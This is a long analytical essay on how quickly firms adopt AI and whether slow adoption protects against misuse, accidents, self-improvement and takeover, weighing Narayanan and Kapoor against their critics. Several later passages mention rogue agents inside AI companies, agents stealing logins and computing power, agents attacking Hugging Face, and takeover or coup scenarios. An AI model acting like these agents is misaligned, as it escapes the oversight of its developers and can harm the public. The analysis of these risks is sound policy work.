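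Unreliable performance slows innovation. If an AI agent needs 20 steps to book a business trip and gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will book only 36 per cent of trips without a mistake. A model that does very well on single steps can therefore still make a poor product. Practice helps, but it is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies had to expand their tests gradually to avoid endangering people.

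Products also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced buyer at a factory may know which supplier always delivers late and who to call about it, but a model can't learn this from documents that leave it out. So developers have to learn how people work in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Firms may also be unwilling to share the data that would help.

Safety concerns slow adoption wherever errors can hurt people. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so doctors had already spotted some of the cases it caught. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that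 predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

People also need time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

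### Why electric factories took forty years

Reorganising work can take longer still. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but nearly 40 years passed before the benefits of electricity appeared in productivity statistics. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

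In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines close to the engine. The whole shaft had to turn even if workers needed only one machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little.

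The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then occupy a single floor, with the machines in the order workers used them. Owners had to put up new buildings, and managers had to learn how to run production lines, give workers more autonomy and train them differently. In the 1920s manufacturing productivity grew by about 5 per cent a year. David estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in growth.

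Some causes of the delay in adopting electricity don't apply to AI. Steam engines and factory buildings lasted for decades, and owners had little reason to scrap them while they still worked. Electricity was also expensive until large power stations brought the price down. A firm can start using AI on the computers it already owns, for a small monthly fee.

AI also changes while firms learn to use it, which could speed up or slow adoption. Better models are useful for more jobs, but Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that colleges struggle to offer advanced AI courses that don't quickly become obsolete.

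The electrification example doesn't give a date for AI either, because the date depends on the starting year. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is 2062, while forty years from the neural-network breakthroughs of 2012 is 2052. Electrification is good evidence that a powerful technology can have little effect on productivity until people reorganise their work around it, but it is much weaker evidence of how long that will take for AI.

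### How many people and firms use AI?

Estimates for the United States vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 per cent of firms used AI. A survey of executives found that 78 per cent of people worked for a firm that used it. In a survey of individuals, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for work, 35 per cent had done so in the previous week, and 12 per cent used it daily.

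These results are compatible. If nine shops with five employees each don't use AI and one company with 1,000 employees does, only 10 per cent of the firms use AI, but 96 per cent of the employees work for a firm that uses it. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of all firms and employ 56 per cent of the workers.

The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to change over time, because it covers all kinds of firms and appears every two weeks. Until autumn 2025 the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. According to the think tank EIG, the share of firms answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent in early 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in any business function, such as accounting or marketing, and the share rose to 17.3 per cent. Most of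 that increase probably came from the new wording.

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 21.8 per cent for late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent for early October. The bureau then changed the question again, to comply with an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The second survey with this wording, for late October, found 25.0 per cent.

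Large firms are well ahead in adopting AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time to smooth out the noise. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share that used AI rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October. A year earlier, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* had reported a sharp fall in use among the largest businesses and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The rise since then suggests that a few months of data are not a reliable guide to the trend.

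Other surveys give higher figures for less representative groups. According to a regional survey quoted in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*, more than 60 per cent of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the New York area used AI in 2026, up from 40 and 26 per cent in 2025. The financial technology company Ramp tracks its customers' spending, and St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September. Ramp's index excludes free tools and doesn't measure how much each business uses AI.

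Hundreds of millions of people also use AI outside work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* compares how fast generative AI is spreading with how fast personal computers spread in the 1980s. But trying a chatbot is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer was, because anyone can try one for free, while a computer then cost thousands of dollars.

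OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that it was close to $70 billion. Growth that fast suggests that firms are doing more than experimenting. But Allen suggests that a few uses, such as software engineering, might account for enough demand to justify the industry's investment, so revenue could rise quickly while most of the economy changes little. Mint cited an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that the industry would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify that investment, up from about $50 billion in late 2025.

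### How much has AI changed the work?

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a special Census survey and finds that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had taken part in its training programme and found that 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their main operations (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, Tribune, 2026). Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, found that the average number of AI technologies per business changed little between 2023 and June 2026.

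AI has had little effect on business results so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

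The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of all respondents reported any benefit to operating profit, about the same as the year before, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*. The respondents were not a representative sample. A firm can also benefit before its accounts show it, for instance if it spends the first savings on training, but a large gain across the whole business would be hard to miss.

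Software shows most clearly where the gains from AI get lost, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else and websites record each step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared those who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

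| Measure of output | Increase with all the AI tools studied |
|---|---|
| Batches of code changes | 180 per cent |
| Projects worked on | 50 per cent |
| Software releases | 30 per cent |

The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, to agents that complete whole tasks alone. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the fact that people still have to review the code and manage its release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next step, is low, at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, and a higher value means that code can more easily replace that effort.

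A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both equal to 1 before AI. If the two are equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

Output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI raises C to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even with infinite code, output would rise by only 26 per cent. Doubling H would double that upper limit, from 1.26 to 2.52. Once AI has made code plentiful, further progress in writing it therefore adds almost nothing unless the human steps also become faster.

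In his *Persuasion* interview, Narayanan estimates that the two parts of a software engineer's job that people still do, deciding what to build and delivering the finished product, each take about a third of the time. Building the product takes the rest. If AI reduced the building time to zero and nothing else changed, each project would take two thirds as long, and the engineer could finish 50 per cent more projects. He thinks the other two parts have expanded to fill some of the time saved.

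Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen across them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. Some of the benefit could also be in software that companies build for their own use, which the study doesn't cover. The study is observational, so developers who chose to adopt AI may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed.

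### When would nearly every firm use AI?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users remain. The simplest such curve is the logistic, in which the odds of use grow by the same percentage each year. For AI, the odds are the share of firms that use it divided by the share that don't.

The Census figures, rounded, are 18 per cent at the end of December 2025 and 22 per cent at the end of July 2026. The calculation has four steps:

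1. The odds were 18/82, or 0.220, in December and 22/78, or 0.282, in July.
2. They grew by a factor of 1.285 in seven months, which is a factor of about 1.54 a year.
3. At 90 per cent adoption the odds would be 90/10, or 9, which is 31.9 times their level in July.
4. The time needed is the logarithm of 31.9 divided by the logarithm of 1.54, or about 8 years.

On this curve, 90 per cent of firms would use AI by about the summer of 2034. But a logistic curve that ends at 100 per cent can pass exactly through any two rising points, so fitting it to these two leaves no data to test it. The projected date also depends heavily on which points are used. The next table repeats the calculation with the unrounded results from Kent Applied.

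| Surveys used | Share of firms | Years from the later survey to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 and early February 2026 | 17.3 and 17.5 per cent | 62 |
| Mid-November 2025 and late July 2026 | 17.3 and 21.8 per cent | 8.3 |
| Mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 | 17.3 and 24.6 per cent | 6.6 |
| Late July and early October 2026 | 21.8 and 24.6 per cent | 4.0 |

Much of this variation is noise. The February figure was 1.4 points lower than the one two weeks before, and it is unlikely that so many firms stopped using AI that quickly. The last row might reflect a real acceleration, but it covers only ten weeks.

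The curve may also level off well below 100 per cent. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that most firms without AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. If 40 per cent of firms never find a use for it, adoption can't exceed 60 per cent. But some firms that see no use for AI now may change their minds as products improve.

Firms' own plans can be used instead of curve-fitting to forecast adoption, at least over short periods. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed. Tran reports that firms' answers in July 2026 implied a rise of 3 percentage points over the next six months. The share rose by 2.8 points in the first ten weeks of that period, so the forecast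 may prove too low.

Even an accurate forecast would cover only adoption. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafted an email with AI or the whole firm reorganised around it. Similarly, a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one big motor would have counted as an adopter of electricity decades before the main gains arrived.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI can do some of the work of installing AI, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records. A model can turn recordings of meetings into written instructions, which captures some of the employees' unwritten knowledge. Employees can give it instructions in plain language, so they need less training than earlier software required. If each generation of models makes the next one cheaper to install, past technologies are a poor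 guide to how fast AI will be adopted.

Some evidence supports this. Fullstory reports that 32 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. Such projects would not appear in the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The rapid growth in large companies' use of agents also fits the argument, as does how quickly AI companies have adopted their own tools.

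Evidence from small firms gives less support to the idea that AI makes its own installation easy. These firms have few technical staff, so they should gain the most if the idea is right. In McKinsey's survey, however, the share of smaller organisations that were scaling up agents didn't change in a year. Tran found that many businesses still want basic training, and that some want to equip their staff before they have a strategy for using AI. A coding agent also can't determine who is responsible for an error or get a hospital regulator to accept weaker evidence of safety.

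The argument is therefore strongest for technical costs and weakest for decisions that people want to keep for themselves. New firms like those Mounk suggested could avoid some of these obstacles, but they would still have to win customers and satisfy the same regulators.

Both sides expect more firms to use AI, so we can't use the Census figures to decide between them. A more useful measure would be how long firms take to get from first use to full integration. If AI is making its own adoption easier, firms that started in 2026 should get there much faster than similar firms that started in 2024. This should be true of small and old firms as well as technology companies.

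Researchers could also watch whether software releases begin to catch up with code. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone increased batches of code changes by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, so the increase in releases was 28 per cent of the increase in code changes. With all the tools together, the increases were 180 and 30 per cent, and the ratio fell to 17 per cent. So far the later stages of development are falling further behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If that trend reversed and people also used the software more, it would be strong evidence that AI had begun to remove the human bottleneck.

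Controlled experiments would give the clearest answer about productivity, but they are becoming harder to run. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower at their tasks. It began a larger experiment with newer tools that August, but METR (2026) reports that the results are unreliable, largely because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to understate the benefit. Researchers could avoid this by giving a new tool to some of a company's teams several months before the others, so that nobody has to give up a tool they already use. They would also need to count finished products as well as completed tasks.

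## Does slow adoption protect against catastrophe?

About a quarter of American firms use AI, and most of them use it for only a few tasks. In their 2025 guide to the normal technology view, Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow adoption as protection against danger as well as sudden job losses. They write that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so how fast the models improve is less of a worry. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system.

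But slow adoption delays only some dangers. AI can't cause an accident in a hospital until the hospital uses it. An attacker with a model, however, can launch a cyberattack even if few organisations have adopted AI, and a failure can happen inside an AI company before anyone else uses its models.

### Accidents in hospitals and banks

AI can't misread a patient's scan or approve a bad loan until a hospital or bank starts using it. Slow adoption limits how many people an early mistake can hurt, and gives regulators time to learn from it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety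 helped cause these failures.

They contrast this with social media, where regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, everyone can see whose car it was, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect their users. Slow adoption therefore helps most when people can notice the harm and trace it to a product.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, objects that they look only at the most cautious adopters. Hospitals were slow to trust software that predicts sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. Staff can evidently adopt a tool long before their employer does. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision, and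 a mistake usually harms one patient. A catastrophe would require the same error to occur in many places before anyone could respond.

A technology that is adopted slowly can still fail quickly once organisations depend on it. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part. Traders had taken years to automate, which gave regulators time to prepare, but the crash was too fast for regulators to act while it was happening. They introduced new circuit breakers afterwards.

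The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* grants that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but argues that this slowness is a fact about institutions rather than AI, and that even a slow transformation can be unlike any before it. A power grid that doesn't depend on AI today might depend on it in 2050, in which case slow adoption would have postponed the danger of a failure without removing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the grid's operators would by then have decades of experience with smaller failures, which is how most dangerous technologies became safer.

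### Attackers can start at once

In their May 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor separate two arguments that readers often merge. Their forecast about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but they don't claim that slow adoption protects anyone from attackers. They base their view of misuse on the offence-defence balance, because an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow adoption process.

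Average adoption also matters much less for attacks than for the economy, because the economy changes when the typical firm changes, while a single capable user may be enough for an attack.

Unreliability also holds attackers back less than it does firms. An agent that completes a task only 36 per cent of the time is far too unreliable for a hospital, but a criminal can try the same agent on ten companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance of breaking into at least one is almost 99 per cent, and the failed attempts may do the criminal little harm. This applies less to biological weapons, because each failed attempt uses up materials and months of work and gives the police another chance to notice.

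The defenders are mostly organisations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks. The hard part of cyber defence then became repairing flaws fast enough. A hospital that takes a year to install a repair has adopted the defence slowly, and attackers can exploit the flaw during that year. Slow adoption by defenders can therefore make misuse more dangerous.

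### What Thompson accepts and what he doubts

In his May 2026 essay, Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable to automation. He also agreed that bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, early safety failures, and arms races between attackers and defenders are normal for a powerful new technology.

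He then asked what would follow if the normal view was wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If AI could build better AI, it might develop frightening abilities faster than laws and governments could adjust, and the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given AI a 60 per cent chance of reaching that point by 2028. A few weeks earlier, Thompson (2026) had described Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public as part of a wider shift among AI companies from speed to caution.

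According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal because its dangers emerge unexpectedly, even for its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary action by governments. On misuse, they respond by pointing to the drawbacks of such action and the merits of better defences, so their disagreement with Thompson doesn't involve the argument that adoption is slow.

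Thompson's point about surprise is serious, because slow adoption by customers doesn't help if a publicly available model turns out to have a dangerous ability. But surprise also makes central control harder. A licensing office that tests for four known dangers can miss a fifth, just as a developer can. The possibility of surprise is a better argument for delaying a new model's public release than for requiring any particular test.

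### The fastest adopters

No organisation can adopt AI faster than the companies that make it. They have the best engineers, they get each model before their customers do, and they don't need a regulator's approval to use it internally. AI Futures Project therefore thinks that the limits on diffusion Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow adoption much less inside these companies.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code merged into the company's production software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' estimate of 90 per cent or more also counts scripts and experiments.

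Engineers still direct and review Claude's work, so neither figure means that Claude builds the software without them. Both figures come from Anthropic itself.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast.

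These figures can all be roughly right. Suppose that writing code takes up half the time a research advance needs, and that AI makes it eight times faster. The advance then takes 56 per cent as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast unless the other half of the work also sped up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, as its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

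Rapid use of AI inside a company matters for safety even if it speeds up research only a little. The company can give a new model important work after a very short trial, or the model can cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

It is less clear how far a failure of this kind could spread without help from organisations that adopt AI slowly. Agents can steal login details and computing power, but to hold on to power against a government they would probably also need money, weapons, or institutions that couldn't function without them. In Cotra's scenario, governments and armed forces have come to rely on the models, so slow adoption by those institutions would still delay that last step.

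### How good is AI at research?

Claude does best when somebody else has defined success. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the size of any one speedup.

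In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

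Claude does less well when it has to choose the goal itself. Anthropic reports that Claude is far behind people at this, and that people are still better at deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Anthropic sees signs that this gap is closing. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's idea was better. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

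Anthropic argues that judgment may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible for improvements to an existing method, but less so for new methods such as the transformer, which Anthropic acknowledges appear only every few years.

### What self-improvement would take

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break this argument into steps in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI might become able to do all AI research without speeding it up indefinitely, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. They therefore ask under what conditions progress would keep accelerating even if companies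 added no more researchers or computers.

Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given level of ability takes less computing to train. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. The strength of the feedback has three parts:

Total feedback = s + (c × r)

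s is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, apart from any help from better AI. c is the percentage rise in AI's capabilities from the same increase in efficiency, and r is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. Progress gradually slows if the total is below 1 and accelerates by itself if it is above 1.

Suppose s and c are both 0.5. If r is 0.6, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. If r is 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up. The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first doubling takes nine months and the feedback stays constant.

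| Total feedback | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.1 | 5 months | 5.6 years |
| 1.5 | 12 days | 2.5 years |

Crossing the threshold would thus change very little at first. With a total of 1.1, the second doubling would take 8.4 months instead of 9, and hardly anyone would notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a number modelled on the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Self-amplification can begin before anyone sees acceleration, and AI can also progress rapidly without it, for example because companies keep buying more computers. A government could therefore act too late if it waited for visible acceleration, or too early if it treated every rapid advance as self-improvement.

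Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for the feedback to sustain itself, research productivity would have to rise by 15 per cent for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They estimate that the actual rise has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that rate would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly fourfold increase required. By this estimate the feedback is too weak, though it has been getting stronger.

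The estimate is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which people tend to overestimate, so the true figure could be lower than 9 per cent. The feedback could also weaken if another input runs short. Researchers need data, human judgment, and computers to run both experiments and the AI that does the research. Better algorithms have also historically depended on more computing power, and electricity or money could limit its growth.

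The philosopher David Thorstad raised several of these problems in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He pointed out that good ideas get harder to find, which makes s smaller. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single slow stage can hold up the whole process, which makes r smaller. Large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance, which suggests c is small too.

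In Thorstad's chip example, density kept doubling for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers. But an AI company could add researchers much faster by running more copies of its model, at least until it ran out of computers. Thorstad was also arguing against the claim that AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He gives good reasons to doubt that, but AI can fail dangerously without such an advantage, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

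### Does fast growth count as a discontinuity?

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at an AI conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the normal technology view is the right way to think about AI's effects "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. This is more cautious than the September 2025 guide, which applied the view even to self-improving AI. He added that he isn't very worried about self-improvement, and that no company's laboratory advance will suddenly put everyone out of work. He said the slowest stage, in which people reorganise their work around AI, takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering.

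AI Futures Project expects self-improvement to begin between about 2027 and 2035, but its model contains no discontinuity. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a gradual increase in AI's share of AI research, it agreed, but replied that continuous growth can still be extremely fast. It compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down. In the table above, a total of 1.5 makes the doubling time for efficiency fall smoothly from nine months to 12 days. Safety therefore depends on whether models improve faster than companies can test them and governments can respond, not on whether there is a discontinuity.

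Faster improvement in the laboratory might still have little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs require, and the narrow ones could improve much faster. Anthropic takes self-improvement more seriously than Narayanan does, but agrees with him on this. It notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner, and expects such limits to set the pace of change for most people.

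The AI Futures Project thinks better AI would remove some of these limits. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, while a teenager learns to drive in months, and the project attributes the difference to how inefficiently today's AI learns. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up a factory's unwritten knowledge much faster. A reader who teaches people to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison, because learners seem to have much of the skill before their first lesson. The project also suggests that a superintelligence could influence officials to cut red tape. That would overcome some of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor see outside the laboratory, but whether AI will gain such abilities is itself in dispute.

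### Armies and governments

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compared civilian AI to nuclear power when discussing accidents. They argued that a country that runs unsafe reactors mostly harms itself, so countries had little reason to compete by neglecting safety. They accepted that nuclear weapons did cause an arms race and that military AI is a concern, but left military AI out of the essay, saying that it involves classified abilities and needs a deeper analysis.

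AI Futures Project considers this a large omission, because AI companies, governments and armed forces are the adopters that matter most in its scenario. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which also serve the public. The project expects military rivalry to discourage governments from regulating these companies.

Armies are often slow to buy new equipment in peacetime, but war can change that quickly. Ukraine made very few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but built more than a million in 2024. The comparison is limited because a drone is much simpler than an AI system that plans operations. Still, it suggests that the forty years factories took to electrify are a poor guide to how quickly an army will adopt technology when it fears defeat.

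Civilian officials can also give AI influence without formal adoption. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also notes that the formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025 resembled what several chatbots suggested when people asked them for one. The government denied using AI for this. Whether or not it did, an official could have obtained such a formula from a chatbot in a few minutes, which would barely affect statistics on hours of use.

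### Which arguments survive?

| Route to harm | Who has to use AI first? | Does slow adoption protect people? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in a hospital, bank or power grid | The organisation or its staff | Yes, until they depend on AI |
| Sudden loss of most jobs | Most employers | Yes |
| Cyberattack or biological attack | The attacker | No, and slow defenders add to the danger |
| Rogue agents inside an AI company | The company | Hardly |
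| Takeover through systems that a state relies on | Government and armed forces | Only while they adopt slowly |
| Coup with the help of AI | The plotters, and often the security forces | Partly, but the plotters have a reason to hurry |

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion is a strong argument against expecting the whole of society to depend on AI within a few years. Slow adoption makes a sudden economic collapse unlikely, and it makes an AI takeover harder wherever the takeover requires civilian institutions to hand over their work. It doesn't protect against misuse, as they say themselves, and it offers little protection against failures inside AI companies. They haven't argued that military adoption will be slow.

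The dangers that remain depend on relatively few organisations and people. So slow adoption is a good reason for governments not to rush into emergency rules for every business that uses a chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving AI companies alone while they test new models or hand research over to those models, or letting an army connect a model to its weapons without safeguards.

Governments can't learn from census surveys whether these dangers are growing. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that would help track AI self-improvement, such as how fast algorithms are improving inside AI companies, how those companies divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Most of this information is available only to the companies, which could share much of it without revealing how their models work.

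## Can stronger defences replace restrictions on AI?

Slow adoption does little to stop a criminal who already has a capable model, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to deal with misuse. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can keep treating patients after hackers lock its computers, whether or not the hackers used AI.

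Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that restrictions become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones, so governments should also reduce the harm a given capability is likely to cause once it has spread. But they proposed this to complement restrictions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject nonproliferation.

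### Four ways to govern a new technology

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens distinguish four approaches to a new technology. Take an AI agent that could help hackers lock a hospital's computers:

- **Risk analysis:** officials estimate how likely and how harmful such attacks are before the developer releases the agent, and set rules to match.
- **Precaution:** officials hold the agent back until the developer shows that it is safe enough.
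- **Liability:** the hospital sues for damages after an attack.
- **Resilience:** the hospital and its suppliers prepare to keep working through an attack.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because people can seldom identify its risks before they deploy it. Liability works better, but victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. Resilience accepts that some attacks will succeed, which a society can tolerate when an attack locks a few hospital computers but not when it kills a billion people.

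Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of society | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to act | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, transparency from developers |
| Defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for software developers to use AI for defence |
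| Spreading AI and authority over it | Open models, competition between developers, several regulators instead of one |

They expect all of these measures to help if AI is a normal technology. But they admit that spreading AI and authority over it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Some measures would be harder to reverse than others. For example, a legislature can merge two regulators, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Someone who worries about superintelligence could therefore oppose open releases of the most capable models and still support most of the measures in the table.

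### Why put the defences outside the model?

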